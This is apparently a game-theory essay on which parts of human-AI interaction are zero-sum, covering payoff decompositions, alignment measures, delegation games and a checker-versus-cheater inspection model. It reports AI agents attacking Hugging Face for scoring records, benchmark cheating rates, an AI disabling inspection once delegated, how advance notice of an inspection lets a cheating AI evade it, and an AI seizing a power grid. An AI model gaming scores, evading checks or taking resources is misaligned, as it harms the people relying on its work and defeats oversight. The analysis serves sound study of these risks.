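Better rules for each task are hard to apply at the scale of current training. Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of reinforcement learning exercises at once and depend on other AI models to set up and monitor them. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that as the number of exercises has grown, it has become harder to check every one for unintended solutions.

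By December, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's comparison, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The new graders may have contributed, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of other training changes or of models getting better at recognising a test.

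## Which parts of human-AI interaction are zero-sum

The agents' attack on Hugging Face harmed the company but wasn't zero-sum, because the agents gained nothing from the harm itself. They would presumably have done just as well if someone had published the scoring records they were looking for.

A situation can involve conflict without being zero-sum. It helps to know how much of the situation is conflict and at what point the conflict arises.

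### Splitting a game in two

Any two-player game is the sum of a zero-sum game and a common-payoff game. If an outcome gives one player A and the other B, then

(A, B) = (½(A − B), ½(B − A)) + (½(A + B), ½(A + B)).

The first bracket on the right is the competitive part, where one player's number is always the negative of the other's. The second is the common part, where the two numbers are equal.

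Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors. Each day, each vendor chooses between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80, and they split the customers evenly if they choose the same place. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the low earner went to the airport instead, the high earner would earn $600 and the low earner $80.

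That move raises the common part from $200 to $340, but it also shifts the competitive part by $160 in favour of the high earner. The low earner would lose $20 overall, so he stays at the beach. Kalai and Kalai solve this with a side payment. They add the best common payoff, $340, to the minimax value of the competitive part, which is $100 for the high earner and −$100 for the low earner. The high earner gets $440 and the low earner gets $240, so the high earner keeps the beach and pays the other vendor $160 a day.

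### A task that an AI can do honestly or game

Suppose a person can delegate a task to an AI or keep it. If the person delegates, the AI can work honestly or game the score. The table shows the AI's competitive part, and the person's is the same number with the opposite sign.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | Person's payoff | Competitive part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person delegates, AI works honestly | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
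| Person delegates, AI games the score | 10 | −4 | 7 | 3 |
| Person keeps the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole game is mixed-motive, since the person and the AI both prefer honest delegated work to no delegation. Gaming halves the common part of their payoffs, so each loses 3, and it also moves 7 from the person to the AI. The AI ends up 4 better off and the person 10 worse off.

Once the person has delegated the task, only the first two outcomes remain. The AI and the person rank them in opposite ways, so the game is now zero-sum in the exact sense. A person who foresees gaming therefore keeps the task, and both get 0 when they could have had 6.

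The opposition is exact only because two outcomes remain. Any disagreement about two outcomes is zero-sum, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. Suppose the AI could also stop and report a problem with the task, which is worth 7 to the AI and 5 to the person. Both would prefer this to honest work with a one-in-five risk of gaming, which is worth 6.8 to the AI and 4 to the person. The game therefore stays mixed-motive even after delegation if the AI has this third option.

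Kalai and Kalai's formula gives each player 6 here, so they would recommend honest work with no side payment. But they assume that the players can make binding agreements. In their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), they note that their results don't cover cases where nobody can observe the gains from cheating afterwards. An AI that games a score without anyone noticing is such a case.

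### Payoffs without a common unit

The split also requires payoffs in comparable units. Kalai and Kalai measure both players' payoffs in money and assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to either player, but an AI's payoffs can't be measured in money this way.

Multiplying the AI's payoffs in the table by 10 leaves the game unchanged, as in matching pennies. But the common part becomes 33 for honest work and 48 for gaming, so gaming looks better for the pair. The ranking flips once a unit of the AI's payoff counts for more than 2.5 units of the person's, and how much it should count is a moral question.

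Some payoffs also don't affect anyone's decision. Suppose the AI gets an extra 4 whenever the person delegates, however it does the work. Gaming still earns it 4 more than honest work, and the person still has the same reason to refuse. But the competitive parts for honest work and gaming rise from 0 and 7 to 2 and 9. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves that the split into two parts is unique, but criticises it for mixing payoffs like these with the ones that affect decisions.

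*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) splits a game into four parts. One is zero-sum, one is common-interest, one affects nobody's decisions, and one is equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. As an example of the last part, suppose two people can each give up £1 to hand the other £3, and care only about their own money. Each does £1 better by refusing, whatever the other does. The same holds if the gift is worth only £1 to the recipient, which makes the game zero-sum, or if giving costs both people £1, which makes it common-interest. Someone who saw both people refuse couldn't tell which of the three games they were playing. Similarly, an AI's refusal to cooperate isn't enough to show that its interests are opposed to people's.

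### Putting a number on agreement

In 2021 Alex Turner asked how to measure the alignment between two players in any game, on a scale from fully opposed to identical interests. One proposal was the covariance of their payoffs, which is positive when the players tend to do well together and negative when one tends to do well when the other does badly. But covariance depends on the units of the payoffs. In matching pennies with random choices it is −0.25, and it becomes −2.5 if we multiply one player's payoffs by 10, although the game is the same.

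Correlation removes this problem by dividing the covariance by the spread of each player's payoffs. It is always −1 in a zero-sum game and 1 in a common-payoff game, as long as the outcome varies. In games between these extremes, it depends on how often each outcome happens, so the payoffs in the delegation example can produce any value from −1 to 1.

| How the two behave | Correlation of payoffs |
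|---|---|
| The person always delegates, and the AI sometimes games | −1 |
| Honest work, gaming and keeping the task are equally common | −0.29 |
| 45% honest work, 10% gaming, 45% kept | 0.29 |
| The AI never games, and the person sometimes keeps the task | 1 |
| The person always keeps the task | undefined |

The last row shows the outcome when the person expects gaming. The measure therefore gives no result in the case where a conflict of interest has stopped the person and the AI from working together.

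Correlation is also the same in both directions, even though one player may help another who gives nothing back. Turner favoured a measure that avoids this problem. It places the result of one player's actual behaviour on a scale from the worst to the best outcome that player could have brought about for the other. An AI that works honestly with probability h scores h once it has the task. The measure is useful for judging conduct, but it doesn't reveal motives. An AI that would like to game the score but holds back because someone is watching also scores 1.

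### Alignment and the ability to cooperate

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, keep what players want apart from how well they pursue it. They first put each player's payoffs on a standard scale, so that two sets of payoffs with the same preferences become identical, and then measure the distance between them. With one natural choice of distance, alignment is

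1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. It runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. The weights behind ρ don't have to match what the players do, and every outcome must get some weight, because people can disagree about things that never happen. The measure is therefore defined even when the person always keeps the task. With equal weights, the AI and the person score 0.20. With the weights in the third row of the table they score 0.41, so the analyst's choice still matters a good deal.

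In a delegation game, several people each hand their decisions to a machine, and the machines then interact. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway or the beach road. The payoffs below list the first car or passenger first.

| Routes (first car, second car) | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
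| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get stuck in traffic. The passengers get 5 in total, when they could have had 10. This is partly due to misalignment, because the first car doesn't take into account that its passenger would enjoy the beach road. But the cars also do badly by their own standards, getting 6 in total when 8 was possible.

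Better cooperation between the cars might not help the passengers much. The cars can reach their total of 8 by sending either car along the beach road, and if they send the second one, the passengers get only 6. Sourbut and colleagues also prove the converse, that machines perfectly aligned with their own users can still settle on an outcome that wastes nearly all the possible benefit. Their main theorem limits how much the people can lose:

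people's loss ≤ misalignment + r × (machines' loss) + miscalibration.

The machines' loss includes both their mistakes and their failures to cooperate, and r converts it into the people's units. Miscalibration occurs when the machines' bargains give some users more weight than the people's own total would. Even machines that are fully aligned, competent and cooperative may then favour the wrong person, although they still waste nothing. They would produce the best total for people if there were no miscalibration.

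In simulations of small random games, people's welfare rose with each kind of alignment and capability, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues think this is because coordination is fairly easy when there are only about ten outcomes. They also assume that only the machines act, so a person in their model can't choose to do the task themselves.

A person who can choose between several AI systems may do better than their results with any one of them would suggest. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) calculates how well a user does with up to six AI providers that have their own goals. The user generally does better when the group as a whole has a lower misalignment score, and adding providers also helps.

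### A cheat and its checker

Under these tools, some interactions between people and AI are zero-sum and others are not. The clearest zero-sum case is an AI looking for an exploit that a checker is trying to catch, if the AI cares only about getting the exploit through and the checker cares only about stopping it.

Minimax reasoning is the right approach to inspections. Suppose a checker has time to read either the code or the activity log. Reading the code catches 80 percent of tampered tests but only 20 percent of copied answers. Reading the log catches 30 percent of tampered tests and 90 percent of copied answers. A checker that chooses between them with equal probability catches 55 percent of either kind of cheating. If the AI learns in advance which record the checker will read, it can choose the other kind of cheating, and the rate falls to 20 or 30 percent. Advance notice of the inspection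 helps only an AI that cheats, unlike an explanation of the task, which usually helps both sides.

The AI and the developer have partly shared and partly opposed interests, which makes their dealings mixed-motive even when the contest between the AI and the checker is zero-sum. This is because the checker's payoff differs from the developer's. A checker that rejects everything wins by catching every cheat, but the developer gets no usable work. An AI that could have done the work honestly also loses when a checker flags good work by mistake.

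The same distinction applies to contests that developers set up for training. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes training on human preferences as a game between two policies, where each policy's payoff is the chance that its answer is preferred to the other's. These chances add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum between the policies, but as in debate, the person judging isn't a player.

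### A fixed supply

Suppose people and an AI must share 100 units of electricity. If each unit is worth the same to either side, no matter how much that side already has, the division is zero-sum in payoffs as well as in units.

Now suppose neither side can use more than 60 units. If people hold 80, they can hand over 20 without losing anything. The two sides' interests are exactly opposed only over divisions that give people between 40 and 60 units, because outside that range one side holds electricity it can't use.

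Even the simple version is mixed-motive if a fight would destroy resources, as war does in Salib and Goldstein's example. The supply may also change. If the AI could help build a plant that adds 20 units, people who treated electricity as zero-sum might refuse its help, because any offer from it would look like a trick.

### Ordinary delegated work

Most delegated work resembles the delegation example. The person and the AI share a large interest in finishing the job, but their interests conflict wherever gaming would benefit the AI. A person who applies minimax reasoning considers only the worst case, −4, and keeps every task. If the AI would have worked honestly nine times in ten, delegation would have been worth 5 on average, which the person gives up with each task they keep.

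A check may be necessary even when both sides prefer honest work to no delegation. Without one, the person loses 4 on each task the AI games. With these payoffs, the person should delegate without a check only if the chance of honest work is above 40 percent.

That chance varies with the kind of work. In CheatBench's mathematical research category, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 62 percent of the time, and at that rate a person would lose 0.2 on average by delegating. In the five categories where it never cheated, the person would gain close to 6. These rates may be too high for ordinary work because CheatBench tasks usually contain a deliberate temptation to cheat, but a person deciding what to delegate still needs a separate estimate for each kind of task.

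Inspection can also change the incentives. Suppose the person inspects the work and throws it away if the AI gamed the score, which leaves both with 0. If the inspection catches gaming more than 40 percent of the time, the AI does better by working honestly, and the person can delegate. Before delegation, the inspection is in both sides' interests, because it gets them 6 each instead of 0. After delegation, the AI would gain by disabling the inspection if it found a way. An AI's support for oversight before it gets a job is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat that oversight afterwards.

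### An unrelated goal and overwhelming power

Even if an AI could take whatever it liked, the game usually isn't zero-sum when its goal has nothing to do with people. One example is an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers, and which could seize the electricity grid for computing power.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves the grid alone | 99 | 100 |
| The AI takes the grid | 100 | 0 |
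| A disaster destroys the grid and the AI | 0 | 0 |

People and the AI both prefer the first outcome to the last, so the game is mixed-motive. With equal weights, the correlation is 0.49 and Sourbut and colleagues' measure gives about 0.50, much higher than the 0.20 for the person and the assistant. Yet the AI takes the grid and people lose everything. The score is high because both dislike a disaster that neither would choose. It also doesn't measure who gets to decide, and here the AI decides alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes the same kind of loss.

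If people treat this AI as an enemy, they might assume that whatever hurts it helps them, and attack it even when the attack destroys the grid. Trusting it because both sides want to avoid a disaster would be just as mistaken, since that shared interest does not protect the grid.

A bargain is possible in principle, because people would give up a lot to keep the grid and the AI gains only 1 by taking it. But Kalai and Kalai point out that a player who can hurt the other at little loss to itself can demand a lot in return for not doing so. If we treat the payoffs as comparable, then under their formula the AI ends up with 149.5 and people with 49.5, so people hand over about half of what they have. Even this outcome assumes that someone can hold the AI to the agreement, and that people have something to offer that it couldn't just take.

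People are in a much better position if they keep even a little power over the AI. If they could impose a 2-point penalty for seizing the grid, the AI would leave it alone. They would need a penalty of more than 100 points to deter an AI whose preferences were exactly opposed to theirs and which valued taking the grid at 100 and leaving it at 0.
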